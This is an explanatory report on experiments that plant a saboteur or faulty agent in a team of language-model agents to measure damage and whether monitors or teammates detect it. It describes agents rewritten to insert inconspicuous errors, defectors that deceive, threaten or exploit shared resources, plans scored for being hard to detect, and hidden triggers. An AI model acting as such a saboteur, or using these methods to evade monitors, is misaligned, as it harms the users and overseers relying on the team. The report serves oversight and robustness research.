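# Planting a saboteur or faulty agent in an AI team to test whether oversight notices

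## What a planted-agent experiment is

A planted-agent experiment tests oversight in a team of AI agents. An agent here is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task step by step, sending messages and using tools. A multi-agent team splits one task among several agents. Researchers secretly make one member of the team hostile or faulty, let the team work, and record how much damage follows and whether anyone notices. Most of these studies appeared in 2025 and 2026.

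In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted a faulty agent in a coding team made up of an analyst, a coder who writes the program, and a tester who reviews it and delivers the final version. The tasks came from a standard set of 164 short programming problems, with a pass-or-fail check on the finished code. Without interference, the team solved 76.2% of them. The researchers then corrupted the coder without telling the analyst or the tester. When they rewrote the coder's instructions so that it would slip in inconspicuous mistakes, the score fell to 43.3%. When they left its instructions unchanged and inserted errors into its messages to the others, the score fell to 40.9%. Either way, about a third of all the problems went from solved to unsolved, even though the tester was there to review the code. The study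 used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but later studies follow the same basic design.

The planted agent is the team member that the researchers corrupt. Its teammates are the other members, who don't know it is corrupted. The experiment also needs an observer who could notice the problem, which can be the teammates themselves or a monitor. A monitor is a model, a trained detector or a person outside the task that watches the team and raises alerts. In the clean run, the same team does the same task with no planted agent. Attribution means naming the culprit, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong. Because the researchers chose the culprit, they can check whether an observer has named the right one.

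*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) describes an experiment in which all of these parts are easy to see. Four agents cook soup together in a simulated kitchen, talking over a shared chat, and one of them follows hidden instructions.

| Part | Coding team | Kitchen team |
|---|---|---|
| Team and task | Analyst, coder and tester; programming problems | Four cooks; as many soups as possible in 180 seconds |
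| Planted agent, and so the right answer | The coder | Always Player 2, who delivers ingredients |
| Teammates | Unaware of the plant | Unaware of the plant |
| Observer | The tester, as part of its normal job | The other three cooks, through what they write in the chat |
| Clean run | Same team and problems, no inserted faults | Same maps and random seeds, no planted agent |

Everything except the plant has to stay the same between the two runs. In the kitchen, shared random seeds give each planted episode a matching clean one. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged the messages between agents rather than the agents themselves, and they sent their clean runs through the same interception software with the messages unchanged. Otherwise, a glitch in the software could be mistaken for an effect of the fault. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent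 Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a toolkit that inserts faults into messages, model calls or tool calls and keeps matching records of clean and disturbed runs, although users still have to compare the records themselves.

A planted agent can also fail to misbehave. Huang and colleagues found that agents ordered to make mistakes sometimes made none, partly because they lost track of the hidden order once teammates began asking for corrections. If such runs count as planted runs, the team looks more robust than it is, and an observer that stayed silent seems to have missed a fault that never occurred. Experimenters therefore use a manipulation check, a test that the planted agent behaved as intended. Zhou and colleagues did the equivalent for messages by comparing what the sender wrote with what arrived and setting aside runs that ended before the fault could occur.

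The experimenter must also check that the observer had a chance to notice the fault. *SSCBench* (2026), a study of 1,191 faulted runs of tool-using agents, says an agent relied on a false fact despite contrary evidence only if that evidence became visible before the agent first used the fact. Similarly, a tester in a team can't be said to have overlooked a bad line of code it never received.

### Why researchers plant faults

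Zhou and colleagues give the usual reasons for not waiting for communication faults to occur on their own: many are too rare, too dependent on timing, or too dangerous to reproduce on a live system.

The larger obstacle is identifying which agent caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had three experts name the responsible agent and step in each of 184 failures. An error counted as decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors met that test, the experts blamed the earliest. Even with this rule, the experts together spent about 84 hours, close to half an hour per failure, and each was unsure about between 15% and 30% of the labels. In many logs several agents had made mistakes,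 and the experts had to judge whose was the most serious. The best automated method, using language models from early 2025, named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

Later benchmark builders have tightened the procedure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators finalised a label only when they all agreed. This makes the labels more credible, but they are still reconstructions made after the event.

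Planting gets round this, since the researchers know which agent they corrupted. But they can only infer, by comparison with clean runs, whether that agent caused a particular failure. The coding team failed 23.8% of its problems with no agent planted, so some failures in the planted runs would have happened anyway, and another agent may have caused them.

### Fault injection, Byzantine generals and bad apples

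Engineers have long damaged their own systems on purpose. Early fault injection imitated hardware errors in a computer's processor and memory. Later tools, according to a short history by Zhou and colleagues, delayed, duplicated or corrupted network traffic and disturbed messages between a large application's separate services. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies one branch of this work, chaos engineering, to language-model agents. It traces the practice to Netflix, whose "Simian Army" caused failures in its production systems to check that they could cope. Ordinary networks catch or repair many faults with checksums and retransmission, but when agents write to each other in plain English, a message can lose a requirement and still read well, so nothing flags the error.

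A component that gives conflicting information to different parts of a computer system can do more harm than one that stops working. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents this kind of failure as a story about generals camped around a city, who must agree by messenger on whether to attack even though some of them may be traitors. With ordinary messages, whose content the sender controls completely, a method can guarantee agreement among the loyal generals only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal, so three generals cannot cope with a single traitor. If a lieutenant receives the order to attack and a second lieutenant reports that the commander said to retreat, either the commander or the second lieutenant is lying, but the first lieutenant cannot tell which from the messages. In the terms used here, he has noticed the fault but cannot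 attribute it. If the generals can send signed messages that nobody can forge, the problem has a solution for any number of traitors.

This theory helps less with language-model teams than the likeness suggests. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theory's threat models do not cover agents that talk in free-form natural language. The proofs also assume that a loyal general carries out his algorithm exactly, whereas a loyal language model may misread a message or give in to a confidently worded one. Lamport and colleagues also had a different aim. They wanted the loyal generals to agree despite the traitor, and their conditions do not require anyone to identify him.

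The phrase "bad apple" comes from the study of human teams, as does an early argument for planting one. Felps, Mitchell and Byington (2006), in *How, When, and Why Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, reviewed evidence that one member who keeps withholding effort, spreading a bad mood or breaking norms of respect can harm a whole group. They also saw that questionnaires could not establish whether such a member had caused a group's failure or had only been labelled a bad apple because of it. After a failure, people read ambiguous conduct as bad and tend to blame whoever they dislike or whoever fits in least. Real cases are also infrequent, and few organisations welcome researchers who want to study them. One of the remedies they proposed was to use a confederate, an accomplice of the experimenter who behaves badly on purpose.

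Felps ran an experiment of this kind, described in This American Life's *Ruining It for the Rest of Us*. He gave small groups a task and had an actor in the group play a jerk, a slacker or a depressive. Within 45 minutes, according to the program, the others had started to behave the same way. Coding Horror's blog post *The Bad Apple* gives the loss in group performance as 30 to 40%, but this figure warrants caution because it comes from a popular retelling, not from published data.

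Mainly the method carries over to AI teams. Felps and colleagues left sabotage out of their definition because it hurts the organisation rather than the teammates, and they left out lack of ability because teammates tend to sympathise and make up for it. Experimenters now plant both in AI teams. Heo and colleagues use the bad-apple name but chose not to adopt the human categories, which rest on social mechanisms that their agents do not share.

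### Saboteurs and faulty agents

A saboteur is a planted agent with a hidden harmful objective. In one version of the kitchen experiment, Player 2 answers its teammates politely but carries half-prepared ingredients to out-of-the-way tables, so that those doing the later steps have to walk further. In another version, it promises in the chat to do one job and then does a different one. When a teammate objects, it agrees but puts the job off again.

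With corrupted output, by contrast, the agent works in good faith and the researcher damages its result before the teammates receive it. The agent has no secret to protect, and it will often repair the damage if a teammate complains. In some settings, Huang and colleagues even saw higher scores than in the clean runs, partly because a complaint about the inserted error led the agent to fix older mistakes too.

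An agent with degraded competence tries to do the job but does it badly. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) offers an unusually pure case because nobody chose the agent's errors, although it tested single agents and not teams. For each damaged run, the researchers picked one of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) at random, flipped two bits in it, and left the damage in place throughout. Each of the 218 tasks had 15 to 25 damaged runs and 8 to 13 clean ones.

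This report calls agents of the last two sorts faulty agents. They need to be distinguished from saboteurs because a monitor that searches for signs of bad intent may do well against saboteurs but find nothing in an agent that is merely broken. The literature does not always make this distinction in the same way. The coder with rewritten instructions is called "faulty" in its paper, but an agent ordered to do harm and conceal it is closer to a saboteur.

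### Damage, detection and recovery

Damage is the difference in score between clean and planted runs, which was 32.9 points for the coder with rewritten instructions. Recovery is the part of that difference that the team regains. When Huang and colleagues encouraged the agents to challenge one another and added an extra agent to inspect and correct every message, the score rose from 43.3% to 75.0%, a recovery of 31.7 of the 32.9 lost points, or 96.4%.

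Neither figure shows whether anyone identified the coder. A team can repair bad work without asking where it came from. It can also identify the agent responsible and still fail to repair the damage. In the kitchen experiment, teammates pointed to Player 2, the agent that misplaced ingredients, in 97% of episodes but recovered little of the lost output.

Detection therefore has its own measures, which an invented example can illustrate. A monitor gives each of ten runs a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The four runs with a planted agent score 90, 80, 60 and 30. The six clean runs score 70, 55, 25, 20, 10 and 5. The monitor raises an alert at 50 or above.

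| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all runs that really contain a fault | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Recall | Share of faulty runs that the monitor flags | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| False-positive rate | Share of clean runs that the monitor flags | 2 of 6, or 33% |
| Precision | Share of alerts that are correct | 3 of 5, or 60% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random faulty run scores above a random clean one | 21 of 24 pairs, or 0.875 |

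AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of faulty-clean pairs in which the faulty run has the higher score. Four faulty and six clean runs make 24 pairs, and the faulty run scores higher in 21 of them, so AUROC is 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5. Raising the alarm threshold from 50 to 75 removes both false alarms and lowers recall to 50%, but AUROC stays the same because it does not depend on the threshold. A high AUROC therefore shows that the monitor ranks runs well, but does not show that any single threshold gives an acceptable mix of misses and false alarms.

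Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the monitor, and the base rate depends on whether the researchers count teams or agents. If every team in the example has three members, 4 of the 30 agents are planted, which gives a base rate of 13% instead of 40%. For attribution, chance accuracy depends on team size. An observer that picks a name at random is right a third of the time in a three-member team and a tenth of the time in a ten-member team.

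## Ways of making one agent faulty or hostile

All of these measures depend on the planted agent being faulty in the way the researchers intended. Some methods of corrupting an agent produce the intended fault more reliably than others.

| Method | What the researchers fix | What they leave to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten role description | The agent's hidden instructions | How many errors it makes, of what kind, and when |
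| Corrupted messages | The rate and type of error | How serious each error is, and whether the agent later repairs it |
| Full script | Every message and action | How the teammates react |
| False document | What the agent reads | Whether the agent believes it and passes it on |
| Hidden trigger | The condition that starts the misbehaviour | Whether the condition ever arises, and when |
| Altered weights | The model behind the agent | Which errors the change produces |

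Researchers have complete control over what the agent does if they script it fully. They have somewhat less if they corrupt messages, and less still if they rewrite the agent's role. If they use a false document or alter the agent's weights, they control the cause of the fault but not the behaviour that follows. If they use a hidden trigger, they may not know in advance whether the fault will occur.

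### A rewritten role description

Language-model agents usually start work with a written description of their role, and changing that description is an easy way to corrupt them. Huang and colleagues automated this with a method called AutoTransform, which works on any role. A language model reads the description, identifies the agent's task, and lists ways of doing it wrong that the other agents would be unlikely to notice. It then rewrites the description to include them, while keeping the agent's normal duties.

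After that, the agent decides what to get wrong, so the researchers could not, for example, guarantee syntax errors in 20% of a program's lines.

The results also depend on how well the model follows its hidden instructions. With GPT-3.5, rewriting an agent's role lowered team scores by an average of 11.4 points out of 100, slightly less than the 12.1 points lost when the researchers corrupted messages instead. With GPT-4o, rewriting the role lowered scores by 18.2 points and corrupting messages lowered them by 11.3. Huang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o following the hidden instructions better, whereas GPT-3.5 tended to lose track of them as the conversation grew longer. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, so a stronger model strengthened both the saboteur and its teammates. A larger drop with a newer model therefore does not necessarily mean that its teams are worse at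 catching errors.

### Corrupted messages

The same researchers' other method, AutoInject, corrupts an agent's messages without changing the agent itself. It corrupts each message with probability P_m, which is 1.0 by default. Within a corrupted message, a language model writes faulty replacements for a share P_e of the lines or sentences, which is 0.2 by default.

Suppose a coder sends 10 messages of 50 lines each. With P_m = 1.0 and P_e = 0.2, every message contains 10 bad lines:

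10 × 1.0 × 50 × 0.2 = 100 bad lines

With P_m = 0.2 and P_e = 0.4, an average of two messages contain 20 bad lines each:

10 × 0.2 × 50 × 0.4 = 40 bad lines

The 100 is exact, but the 40 is an average, because each message has its own 20% chance of corruption. In about 11% of runs (0.8 to the power of 10), none of the ten messages is corrupted. In about 12%, four or more are, which means at least 80 bad lines. Unless the researchers check for fault-free runs, they will count them as runs with a planted fault.

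Huang and colleagues varied both settings on programming problems, using six different teams of GPT-3.5 agents. They concluded that corrupting more messages does more harm than adding errors to each message. When they corrupted every message and raised P_e from 0.2 to 0.4, scores fell quickly. Scores fell by less when they held P_e at 0.2 and raised P_m from 0.2 to 0.4. These results seem to contradict their conclusion, but the first change adds more errors than the second. In the ten-message example, the first adds 100 bad lines and the second adds an expected 20. A fairer test would compare P_m = 0.2 and P_e = 0.4 with P_m = 0.4 and P_e = 0.2, because both give an expected 40 bad lines, spread over two messages in the first case and four in the second.

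The runs with few corrupted messages (P_m = 0.2) support the conclusion better. The damage levelled off as P_e rose from 0.4 to 0.6, and three of the six teams scored higher at 0.6 than at 0.4. Messages with that many errors were so obviously wrong that teammates asked for corrections.

In most teams, semantic errors did more damage than syntactic ones. The study defines a semantic error as a line that makes sense in itself but doesn't do what the task requires, such as a loop that starts at 1 instead of 0. It defines syntactic errors as violations of logical or factual correctness. Programmers normally use "syntactic error" for code that breaks the rules of the language, and the study's discussion of its results mostly fits that meaning. Huang and colleagues suggest that models trained on a lot of code can detect a broken line more easily than a plausible but wrong one, which resembles correct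 code.

Syntactic errors had little effect on the team of analyst, coder and tester, which used an external compiler to check that the code would run. Planting only syntactic errors in such a team would mostly test the compiler. Comments in the code could also mislead reviewers. In one case, a team that had caught a bug let the same bug pass once the code included a comment that it had been fixed.

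A team's score may fall only slightly even when its agents miss planted errors. Planted faults lowered scores by an average of 22.6 points in programming, 9.9 in mathematics, 5.4 in judging texts and 4.7 in translation. But Huang and colleagues note that teammates often overlooked errors when translating or judging texts, because these tasks had no strict standard of correctness.

### When planted errors help

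Planted errors sometimes raised the score above that of the clean runs. The largest gain was 12.1%, for a GPT-3.5 team in which two agents debate and a third judges, on the task of choosing the better of two chatbot answers. The largest gain with GPT-4o was 4.2%, for the same kind of team on programming problems.

In one case, a complaint about an error planted in a Fibonacci program led the coder to fix both that error and an older one just above it. For the debating teams, Huang and colleagues suggest instead that debaters running on the same model can get stuck repeating themselves, and that a large enough error can interrupt the repetition.

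Nearly all the gains came from AutoInject, and only one came from a rewritten role. These gains show that the difference between clean and planted runs is a net figure. If the fault ruined some runs but prompted a useful recheck in others, the difference can be close to zero.

### A scripted agent

A fully scripted agent sends the same messages and takes the same actions in every run. Any variation then comes from the teammates, so a script works well for comparing how different teams react to the same fault. But when a teammate asks something the script doesn't cover, an irrelevant answer may give the agent away for reasons unrelated to the harm it is doing, which would make detection look easier than it should.

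In the kitchen experiment, Heo and colleagues avoided this by using one model call to choose the planted agent's next action and another to write its chat messages. They tuned this agent, Player 2, to break its role about 30% of the time. It could reply sensibly to a complaint, but the complaint could not change its behaviour, so the team could recover only if the other three cooks worked around it.

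### A plan that adapts

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, gave their planted agent a plan for the whole experiment and revised it after every round. The agent, a defector, was one of four in GovSim, an existing simulation in which agents share a resource such as a stock of fish. In each of up to 12 rounds, the agents negotiate in plain English and then decide how much to take. If they take too much, the resource collapses.

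The researchers drew up six kinds of defection, mostly from game theory:

- Greedy exploitation: the agent takes more than its fair share.
- Strategic deception: it makes promises that it doesn't intend to keep.
- Threat: it warns of harm unless the others give way.
- Punishment: it hurts agents that break the rules or compete with it, even at a cost to itself.
- First-mover advantage: it acts early, so that the others have to accept what is left.
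- Panic buying: it grabs resources because it fears that the others will do so first.

Four components, all built on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, turn one of these descriptions into behaviour. Before the run, a generator writes five plans, each setting out what the agent should take and say in every round. A verifier discards plans that break the rules of the simulation or don't fit the intended behaviour. A scorer gives each remaining plan four marks between 0 and 1 and keeps the plan with the highest average:

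s = (f + u + d + p) / 4

Here f is fidelity to the intended behaviour, u is the agent's expected gain, d is how hard the plan would be to detect, and p is how persuasive its messages are. During the run, a refiner adjusts the plan for the remaining rounds in response to what the other agents have said and done.

The marks need some caution, because one winning plan for greedy exploitation got full marks for being hard to detect even though the agent openly announces in its messages that it will take as much as it can. The plan's four scores were 0.98, 0.95, 1.0 and 0.85, an average of 0.945. The 2025 preprint measures the damage that defectors do, but does not test whether the other three agents recognise them.

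Kulshreshtha and colleagues report that cooperative teams sustained the resource for all 12 rounds, while a defector could make it collapse within 1 to 7. But only two of the six models achieved perfect runs without a defector.

| Model | Average rounds survived, clean runs | Average rounds survived, with a defector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
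| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Mistral 7B teams exhausted the resource after one round with or without a defector, so looking only at the runs with a defector would have been misleading. GPT-5-mini teams with a defector still reached the last round in a fifth of their runs.

Much of the damage came from how carefully the researchers prepared the saboteur. They combined survival, gains, equality and restraint into a health score, on which a GPT-4.1-mini team with no saboteur scores 100. A saboteur with a single unselected plan lowered the score to 51.1. Choosing the best of several plans lowered it to 27.0, adding the verifier lowered it to 23.0, and adding the refiner lowered it to 16.1. A team that looks fairly sturdy against a hastily written saboteur may do much worse against a carefully prepared one.

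To check that the defectors behaved as intended, the researchers had three human annotators divide up 30 runs of the fishing scenario, five for each kind of defection, and mark whether the intended behaviour was present. They found it in 29, which the study reports as 96.7% accuracy. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 83% to 99%. The main text lists the one failure under panic buying, but the table of results lists it under strategic deception. More importantly, the sample contained no clean runs. The figure is therefore a kind of recall, with no false-positive rate to show how often the annotators would have seen greed or deception in an ordinary negotiation.

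### A false document

An agent can also do harm without hostile instructions if it relies on false information. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had teams of three agents debate questions of common sense, fact and morality. They gave some agents a passage supporting a wrong answer, presented as extra information. All agents followed the same debate rules, and none were told to deceive.

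An extra passage might distract an agent even if it were true. To separate distraction from the effect of false information, the researchers first tested single agents with several kinds of passage. False passages relevant to the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant passages and meaningless filler changed it by at most 6 points, except in one case where it changed by 19. Planting a false document therefore has little effect unless the document is relevant to the question the agent has to answer.

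Two other language models checked whether each passage contradicted the right answer and supported the intended wrong one. Only 27% of the passages for factual questions and 37% of those for moral questions did both. On the tasks with two possible answers, these passages did three to seven times as much damage as the rest. Becker and colleagues used only passages that passed the check in their debates, so their results describe misinformation at its most effective.

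Even after seeing the false passage, the misinformed agent opened with the intended wrong answer in only 30% to 64% of debates.

### A hidden trigger

An agent with a trigger behaves normally until some condition arises, then departs from its task. This suits experiments that measure how long detection takes, because the researchers know exactly when the change happens and the teammates can compare the agent's later behavior with a record of its earlier good conduct.

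Some of the defectors in GovSim work this way. Under one punishment plan, the agent takes at most eight units per round for the first six rounds. Once a teammate takes 15, the agent takes 40 in every remaining round. This agent announces its rule in advance, whereas an agent with a hidden trigger would not reveal it. Researchers can put the condition in the agent's instructions, as here, or train it into the model.

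Of the six kinds of defection, punishment left the resource most stable. Kulshreshtha and colleagues attribute this to punishment starting only when another agent breaks the rules. If all the teammates behave well, the planted agent only issues warnings, and the run doesn't test how the team would cope with punishment.

### Altered weights

Researchers can also change the model behind the agent rather than what the agent reads. They can train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, or damage its weights at random, as in the study of flipped bits described earlier. Neither method gives the agent a secret instruction that it could forget or reveal.

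Training gives some control over the kind of misbehaviour but complicates the comparison with clean runs. It can change a model's style or general ability as well as its aims, and a monitor might then identify the planted agent by style alone. A fair clean run would use a model that had received a similar amount of harmless training. Random damage gives no control over the kind of error. One flipped bit may have no visible effect but another may make the output useless, so researchers need many damaged runs to learn what is typical.

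### Checking that the plant worked

Researchers who skip the manipulation check, and so count failed plants as real ones, can distort both the damage figure and the monitor's score.

In a hypothetical example, a team solves 80% of its problems in clean runs and 40% when an agent sabotages the work. Researchers plant a saboteur in 100 runs, but it sabotages the work in only 70. The team solves 28 problems in those 70 runs and 24 in the other 30, so its success rate over all 100 is 52%. If the researchers count all 100 runs as sabotaged, they will conclude that sabotage lowers the success rate by 28 percentage points, when it actually lowers it by 40. They will also underestimate the monitor's recall. If the monitor flags 49 of the 70 sabotaged runs and none of the others, its recall is 70%, but the researchers will calculate 49%.

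Agents told to sabotage a team's work don't always do it. In a game-building exercise described in AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, GPT-5.1 forgot to sabotage and Sonnet 4.6 refused. Refusal can also change what kind of agent the experimenter ends up testing. *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes a small experiment, with six test runs and five control runs, in which one member of a research team refused direct instructions to commit scientific fraud. The experimenter then gave it a misleading private briefing about the standards it should enforce, which it consistently followed. Because the agent believed it was upholding standards while it distorted the research, it was a faulty agent in this report's terms, not a saboteur.

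Discarding every run in which the agent did no harm can throw out some of the team's successes, because sometimes the agent does no harm only because its teammates stopped it. In Huang and colleagues' study, for example, requests for corrections made agents lose track of their hidden instructions. A safer method is to check what the agent did before anyone could respond, as Becker and colleagues did by recording its answer in the opening turn. Researchers can then report results both for all runs with a planted agent and for those in which the agent began to act on its faulty or hostile role.

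The check should also cover whether the agent misbehaves in the intended way. Heo and colleagues tested whether each version of Player 2 mainly caused the type of trouble they had designed it to cause. Without this test, a difference between two kinds of saboteur might only reflect how well the researchers had built each one.

The checker should also see clean cases, without knowing which they are. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used this blind design to test its own audits, although it audited individual models rather than teams. A human auditor, working with an automated auditing agent, examined three saboteur models and two benign ones. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. The saboteurs did not try to hide what they were doing, so a similar check might still miss a saboteur that hides its sabotage well.

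## How the team's structure carries or absorbs the damage

When a planted agent sends a wrong message, the harm depends partly on who receives it and what they can compare it with. The error may reach the final answer if each agent sees only the previous agent's work, but a team member who compares several independent answers may stop it.

### Teams as directed graphs

A team's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. Researchers often write it as a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of agents and E is the set of one-way links between them. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), a link runs from agent i to agent j if j receives messages from i, so two agents that can write to each other have a link in each direction. A wrong message can get from i to j only along a path of links, and every agent on that path has a chance to stop it.

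*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, lists the common topologies as complete, chain, ring, tree and star graphs. Some studies add random graphs.

| Topology | Who can write to whom | Connected pairs among six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, or linear | Each agent writes only to the next | 5 |
| Ring | Each agent exchanges messages with two neighbours | 6 |
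| Star | A central agent exchanges messages with all the others, who cannot write to each other | 5 |
| Tree | Each agent except the one at the top has a single superior | 5 |
| Flat, or complete | Every agent exchanges messages with every other | 15 |
| Random | Chance decides which pairs are connected | 6 on average, if each pair has a 40% chance |

The planted agent's position can matter as much as the team's shape. In a star, where all messages go through one central agent, a planted agent at the edge can reach the others only through that central agent, which may filter what it sends. At the centre, the planted agent reaches everyone directly and relays everything the others learn about each other's work.

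"Hierarchical" has no settled meaning, so two studies of "hierarchical" teams may have tested quite different structures. Huang and colleagues formally define it as a tree whose links all point away from one agent at the top. But they also describe it as A → (B ↔ C), where B and C talk to each other, which that definition doesn't allow. In one of their hierarchical teams, two debaters send arguments up to a judge. Zhou and colleagues use the word for a supervisor who delegates to a single worker and then checks the result.

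### One wrong message in two teams

Suppose a shop wants a program that gives free delivery on orders of €50 or more. In a chain, an analyst writes the specification, a coder writes the program and a tester checks it. The coder is the planted agent, and its program gives free delivery only on orders above €50.

Only the tester can now stop the error. It will catch it if it has the shop's original request and tries an order of exactly €50. If it has only the coder's message, which describes the rule as "above €50", the program matches that description and passes. The tester has no link back to the coder, so if it finds the error, it has to fix it alone.

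Now suppose three coders write the program independently and a judge chooses between the results. The judge tries an order of exactly €50, and two programs deliver it free while the third charges for delivery. The judge can see that the programs disagree and go back to the shop's request, without suspecting any of the coders.

This arrangement can fail too. Honest coders that run on the same model may make the same mistake, or they may read the planted agent's draft and copy it. If the agent that briefed them wrote "above €50", all three programs will apply the same wrong rule. If the judge is the planted agent, it can pick the wrong program.

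Simple arithmetic shows how much the number of answers matters. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each honest agent is right 90% of the time, the planted agent is always wrong, and the majority decides.

| Team | Right answers, clean run | Right answers, one planted agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 agents | 97.2% | 81.0% |
| 5 agents | 99.1% | 94.8% |

A team of three agents with one planted member does worse than one honest agent working alone. Adding two honest agents cuts the loss the planted member causes from about 16 percentage points to about 4. In a chain, if each of k reviewers catches an error with probability c, the error survives with probability (1 − c)^k, so a quarter of errors get past two reviewers who each catch half. These figures all assume that agents make mistakes independently, which is doubtful when they run on the same model.

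### Six teams compared

Huang and colleagues compared three structures using six existing multi-agent systems, two for each structure. They planted one faulty agent at a time and ran the teams on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

| System | Structure | Agents | Planted agent | Agent that gives the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, modelled on a software company | Linear | 5 | Code engineer | Test engineer |
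| Self-collaboration, the coding team described earlier | Linear | 3 | Coder | Tester |
| Camel, in which one agent refines another's work | Flat | 2 | Assistant | User |
| SPP, in which one model plays several characters | Flat | 2 to 5 | Programmer | AI assistant |
| MAD, a debate | Hierarchical | 3 | Debater | Judge |
| AgentVerse, which recruits agents as it needs them | Hierarchical | 4 | Solver | Critic |

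The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to compare. Scores ran from 0 to 100. In the clean runs, the three structures scored within 3 points of each other on either model. With a planted agent, they lost the following number of points on average:

| Model and method | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
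|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rewritten role | 17.4 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-3.5, corrupted messages | 17.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o, rewritten role | 37.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o, corrupted messages | 23.0 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Mean | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

Hierarchical teams lost the least performance and linear teams the most in all four conditions. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' advantage to the higher-level agent, such as the judge in a debate, which sees several answers from agents doing the same sub-task.

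Hierarchical teams also lost the fewest points in a follow-up with Llama 3.1 70B, but whether flat or linear teams lost the most depended on the method. Rewriting the planted agent's role lowered hierarchical teams' scores by 9.2 points, flat teams' by 37.8 and linear teams' by 61.9. Corrupting its messages lowered hierarchical teams' scores by 20.5 points, flat teams' by 40.2 and linear teams' by 35.1.

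The paper's abstract gives the hierarchical teams' loss as 5.5%, while its conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2%. The first figure is a drop of 5.5 points, averaged over both models and both methods. The other two match the relative losses with GPT-3.5 alone, since 6.43 points is 12.1% of the clean score of 53.00, and 4.88 points is 9.2% of it. In relative terms, the linear GPT-3.5 teams lost about 31% with either method, and the flat teams lost 19% and 26%. The ranking is the same in points and in relative terms, but anyone comparing these figures with another study's needs to know which kind of loss they measure.

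### Whether structure explains the ranking

Only two systems represent each structure, and Self-collaboration and SPP did only the programming task. On the other three tasks, MetaGPT was the only linear team and Camel the only flat one. The programming results with GPT-3.5 show how much systems with the same structure can differ. In these runs, the researchers corrupted every message the planted agent sent.

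| System | Clean score | Semantic errors in 20% of lines | Semantic errors in 60% of lines | Syntactic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT (linear) | 50.0 | 26.8 | 6.7 | 29.3 |
| Self-collaboration (linear) | 76.2 | 40.9 | 18.3 | 75.6 |
| Camel (flat) | 62.2 | 29.3 | 10.4 | 42.7 |
| SPP (flat) | 65.2 | 34.8 | 15.9 | 28.7 |
| MAD (hierarchical) | 62.2 | 53.7 | 47.4 | 67.1 |
| AgentVerse (hierarchical) | 72.6 | 49.4 | 37.8 | 43.3 |

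With semantic errors in 20% of lines, AgentVerse and MetaGPT both lost 23.2 points, though this was a smaller share of AgentVerse's clean score (32% against 46%). Much of the hierarchical advantage in this test came from MAD, the debate team, which lost only 8.5 points. The flat teams lost slightly more on average than the linear ones (31.7 points against 29.3).

The evidence for hierarchy is stronger when the corruption is heavier. With errors in 60% of lines, both hierarchical teams scored above 37, while none of the other four teams reached 19.

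With syntactic errors, however, the linear teams lost the least, an average of 10.7 points, compared with 12.2 for the hierarchical teams and 28.0 for the flat ones. Self-collaboration, one of the linear teams, had an external compiler, and this difference in tools was enough to change how the structures ranked.

Team size is another problem. Camel counts as flat but has only two agents, so when its assistant is faulty, there is no third agent to break a disagreement. In MAD, the planted debater always has an honest opponent working on the same question. This second answer, rather than the judge's authority, may be what protects the debate team. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving a chain two coders working in parallel, or by giving a judge only one answer.

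Huang and colleagues also corrupted GPT-3.5 agents working alone and concluded that all three team structures are more resilient than a single agent, since all three ended up with higher scores. But with corrupted messages, the linear teams lost 17.4 points and the single agent lost 16.3, so the linear teams finished higher only because they had started higher. The extra agents did reduce the loss when a role was rewritten. The linear teams then lost 17.4 points, compared with 26.4 for the single agent.

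### Which tasks and roles suffer most

Programming lost the most in every condition, between 20 and 26 points. The averages for the other tasks are less informative. Most of the loss in translation came from one condition, GPT-4o with a rewritten role, where the score fell by 12.5 points. When the researchers instead corrupted the messages of GPT-4o agents, translation lost only 0.1. Similarly, judging chatbot answers lost 11.9 points with the rewritten role and 3.0 with corrupted messages. Huang and colleagues explain the difference between tasks by the need for rigour, since a small slip can break a program but seldom ruins a translation. On this evidence, though, a capable saboteur can still do considerable harm to tasks that need less rigour.

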